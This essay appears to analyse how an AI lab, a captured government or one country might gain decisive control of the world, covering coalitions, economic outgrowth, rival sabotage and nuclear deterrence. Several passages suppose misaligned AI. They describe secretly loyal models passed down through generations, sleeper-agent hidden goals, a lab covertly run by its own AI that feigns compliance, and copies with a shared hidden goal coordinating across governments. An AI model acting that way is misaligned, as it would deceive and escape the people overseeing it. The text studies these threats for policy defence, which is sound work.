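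Whether the leading AI project would gain such an advantage depends on how far ahead it is and how fast AI improves. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leader is a few months to a few years ahead. Suppose the second project is six months behind. If getting from human-level AI to something vastly better takes ten years of steady progress, the second project will be 95% of the way there when the first one finishes. If it takes one month, the first project will finish five months before the second one starts.

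The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and had the world's largest economy, but it did not take over the world. It hardly tried, so we can't infer from this whether it could have, and readers in Grace's group disagreed about that. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and doubted that losing a few more cities would have defeated it.

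The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a small AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. According to Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a small team would have to find a big improvement in the design of its AI, and the improved AI would then have to help the team find several more. Within hours to months, the AI would have to become better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or at innovating. Machines becoming much smarter than people, even soon, would not be enough, because every other team would also be using its machines to innovate and to protect itself.

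Hanson's main reason for doubt is that most large systems improve through many small details. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do vastly better than another. He also thinks society already knows how to restrain organizations that are smarter and more powerful than any individual. People can sue an organization that harms them, stop dealing with it, or shut it out of political coalitions.

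The point about details has held up poorly. Developers now train one general system that improves at programming, hacking and persuasion together, and a single new generation can bring a large improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Hanson's point about rivals has held up much better. No company has moved far ahead of the others, and at the end of 2025 no developer used more than about 11% of the world's AI compute.

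Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project might get far enough ahead to take control of the world even if progress is gradual. He thinks that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If AI makes progress 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage; at 100 times faster, about four months would be enough. The leader would not have to innovate more than the rest of the world, because it could use everything the others published as well as its own secrets.

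Kokotajlo later wrote, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of the essay's key arguments had an important flaw. One obvious difficulty is that if AI also helps the followers work 10 to 100 times faster, they may close a gap in four months that would once have taken them 30 years. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, which would help the leader, but he was not very confident of this.

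### From a laboratory to a state

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request. An October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

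This fits Christiano's view in 2014 that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's. Anthropic has no police or soldiers, it rents nearly all its chips, and its staff live under American law. If it had refused, the government could have fined the company, prosecuted its executives, or tried to make the cloud companies cut it off.

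But Anthropic complied, so nobody found out how well any of this would have worked. The order shows that the American state can overrule a laboratory whose leaders obey the law. It is much weaker evidence about a laboratory secretly controlled by its own AI. Such an AI would probably have wanted Anthropic to comply too, because defiance would have brought investigators into the building, while compliance meant waiting 19 days. Export controls limit who may receive a technology but don't delete it. An order like this would also be harder to give if the army and the ministries had come to depend on the model.

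A laboratory could gain power over a government by selling it AI systems that are secretly loyal to the laboratory's chief executive. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive who replaces his engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation then does the same to the next, and eventually the army buys one of these systems, without any other human needing to know about the loyalty. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. A misaligned AI that did the company's research could also pass on secret loyalties in this way, without orders from the chief executive.

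The army would test the models it bought, though a laboratory far ahead of the testers might hide the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues want outsiders to examine the models, their training data and their training code. The laboratory's plan would also work only once the army had handed much of its work to AI.

People who already control a government can start with the state and then seek control of a laboratory. The events of June suggest that a letter to the laboratory could give them a good deal of control over it. They also don't need to plant anything secretly in the army.

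### From one state to the rest

Germany is the best-known case of a state that was taken over with few resources and then tried to conquer its neighbors. Hitler needed a few government posts, a mass party and a paramilitary force to take control of it. By the end of 1941 he controlled most of continental Europe, but a coalition with a much larger economy then defeated him.

In *The Economics of World War II* (1998), the economic historian Mark Harrison estimated the output of the great powers on each side. If the United States and the Soviet Union count as Allies throughout, the Allies produced 2.3 times as much as the Axis in 1939, 2.0 times as much in 1941, 3.1 times in 1944 and 5.0 times in 1945. The ratio fell at first because Germany captured France's economy. It rose later because American output grew, Italy changed sides, and the German and Japanese economies collapsed.

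Economic output did not decide everything in the Second World War. Germany beat France in six weeks in 1940, and the Soviet Union held out in 1942 although its economy was producing less than Germany's. Harrison thinks the Axis had a chance while the war was short, and that the size of the two sides' economies mattered more once the early Axis offensives had failed to win the war.

The coalition against Hitler was also very slow to form, taking nearly nine years. Kokotajlo, summarizing a view he opposes, includes the claim that coalitions will act to balance whoever is in front. But the Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and fought him only after he invaded in June 1941, and the United States stayed out until that December.

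A coalition against a country with advanced AI might not have that long. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the speed, nine years of German rearmament and conquest would take about eleven months, but diplomats and parliaments would not work ten times faster. A ruler who attacked nobody might also never provoke a coalition.

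Nuclear weapons have made conquest much harder since 1945. Nine countries have them, and the larger nuclear powers keep some on submarines so that they can retaliate even after a surprise attack. If a country has 200 warheads that could reach an attacker, and the attacker can destroy or intercept 95% of them, ten still get through. Even at 99%, two get through. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's, but the threat of even a few nuclear explosions makes it very dangerous to remove its government by force.

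Advanced AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by finding submarines, improving missile defenses or breaking into the systems that transmit launch orders. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. But an attacker would have to trust new defenses that it couldn't test against a full attack. A misaligned AI might care less than a president about losing cities, though it would presumably care about losing power stations and chip factories. Deterrence also doesn't stop a country from dominating others through trade, or an AI from gaining influence inside governments.

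Rival developers are another obstacle. Someone who took over OpenAI would still have to deal with Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese companies. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the leaders. No government can recall them, so a country that lost access to American AI would still have AI to defend itself with. But that lag could matter a great deal in a fast-moving conflict, as the difference between Sol and Astra suggests. Open-weight models are also available to anyone attempting a takeover.

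### Could one country outgrow the others?

Davidson and colleagues think a coup in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States, could eventually give its leaders control over the rest of the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines one way this could happen, in which the country comes to produce almost all of the world's economic output without attacking anyone.

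If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, output can pay for more workers, who produce more output, and growth itself may speed up. Forethought uses a simple equation in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. If output starts at *Y*₀, then after *t* years it is

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output, the rest of the world has 40%, and *k* is 0.001. At first the country grows by 6% a year and the rest of the world by 4%.

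| Years | Leading country | Everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives infinite output soon afterwards, so physical limits would have to slow growth at some point. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth nearly this much.

The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because the others can trade with each other and grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter, and the United States and its allies have more than half. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

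No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on factories and machines in several countries. Forethought replies that a leader could cut its ties gradually, or accept a few bad months in return for permanent dominance. If ending trade reduced everybody's output by two-thirds, the leader's share of the total would stay the same.

Forethought finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. They would not need to steal it, because American AI companies would want to sell them their services. In Germany, for example, workers would follow the AI's instructions to build robots in German factories, so the next generation of robots would also be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales, and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies.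 Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

A small group that had seized the American government might make that effort more readily than an elected president would. An alliance might also make it, by extending existing chip export controls to shut out authoritarian countries. Its members would have to trust each other, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the alliance together. Within a single country, the government could prevent such a split.

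If one country took over the world by outgrowing it, rival governments would notice, because its growth would be the fastest in history. People might well take that growth for good news, though, especially if they did not know who was running the leading country.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want to keep data centers and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and to give many parties access to the best AI. That would make it harder for one country to get far ahead of the others, and would leave the others with bargaining power if it tried.

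### Would rivals sabotage the leader first?

Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang focus on it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming AI would sabotage the project to protect itself. The sabotage might start with spies and cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs, and go as far as bombing data centers. Because each side can do this to the other, neither can safely race for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

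Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will gain dominance, which would cost it a loss *L*. Sabotage would prevent this with probability *f*, and would cost *W*, including the risk of retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

*fpL* > *W*.

If *p* is 20% and *f* is 50%, the government should act if being dominated would be more than ten times as bad as the consequences of the attack. A government that expected to lose its independence might easily think so. But if the attack risked a nuclear war, *W* could be as large as *L*, and the threat would not be credible.

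Rivals can easily find the biggest data centers, but it is harder for them to tell when to attack. A breakthrough might be better software running in buildings that look the same as before, so a rival that waited for proof might wait too long. Sabotage may gain a rival only a few months, because the leader can repair the damage and still has its researchers. A country with much better AI may also be able to keep intruders out.

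Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states make their threats clear in advance, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that don't reveal commercial secrets. These measures would reduce the chance of an attack by mistake, but they would require countries that distrust each other to cooperate extensively and make decisions quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

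Sabotage by rivals could protect the world from a captured laboratory even if nobody knew it was captured, because rivals respond to how powerful a project is becoming. It would not protect against an AI that never seemed to be helping one country dominate the others.

### One system in many governments

If many governments were already using an AI, it could gain control over them without having to expand from one state to the others. They would be paying for it, and none of them would see an enemy to form a coalition against. Tom Davidson warns in ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that the United States may control nearly all of the most powerful systems. If access to these systems became vital to national security, other governments might feel they had to use them, whatever they thought of the supplier.

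Grace gives a good reason not to equate wide use with control. A company might sell versions of one AI to different organizations, each adapted to its buyer's goals. In a sense that AI would have taken over the world, but its copies would be working for different people, often against each other. She notes that new technologies usually turn out this way.

Her argument assumes that the copies serve their buyers. If training had given them all the same hidden goal, they might cooperate across borders while appearing to work for rival ministers. Suppose each AI system has a 5% chance of such a flaw. If three major powers use different systems whose flaws are independent, the chance that all three systems are flawed is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, but if they all use the same system, it is 1 in 20. To act on the hidden goal, the copies would still need officials to follow their advice or let them act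 without approval. They would also have to coordinate without anyone noticing, or be similar enough to make the same choices separately.

The great powers are unlikely to depend on one supplier. China has its own developers and strong reasons to keep American models out of its ministries. Since June 2026, other governments have also known that Washington can make an American company withdraw its best models. Some may turn to open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers. That would protect them from being cut off, but if many chose the same model, they would share its flaws.

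Like an intrusion into many institutions, a hidden goal would also be hard to keep secret in 50 governments. If each government's security service had an independent 5% chance of discovering it, the chance that none did would be about 8%. A service that found it would have good reason to warn its allies, but they could act on the warning only if they still had people or other systems able to take over the work.
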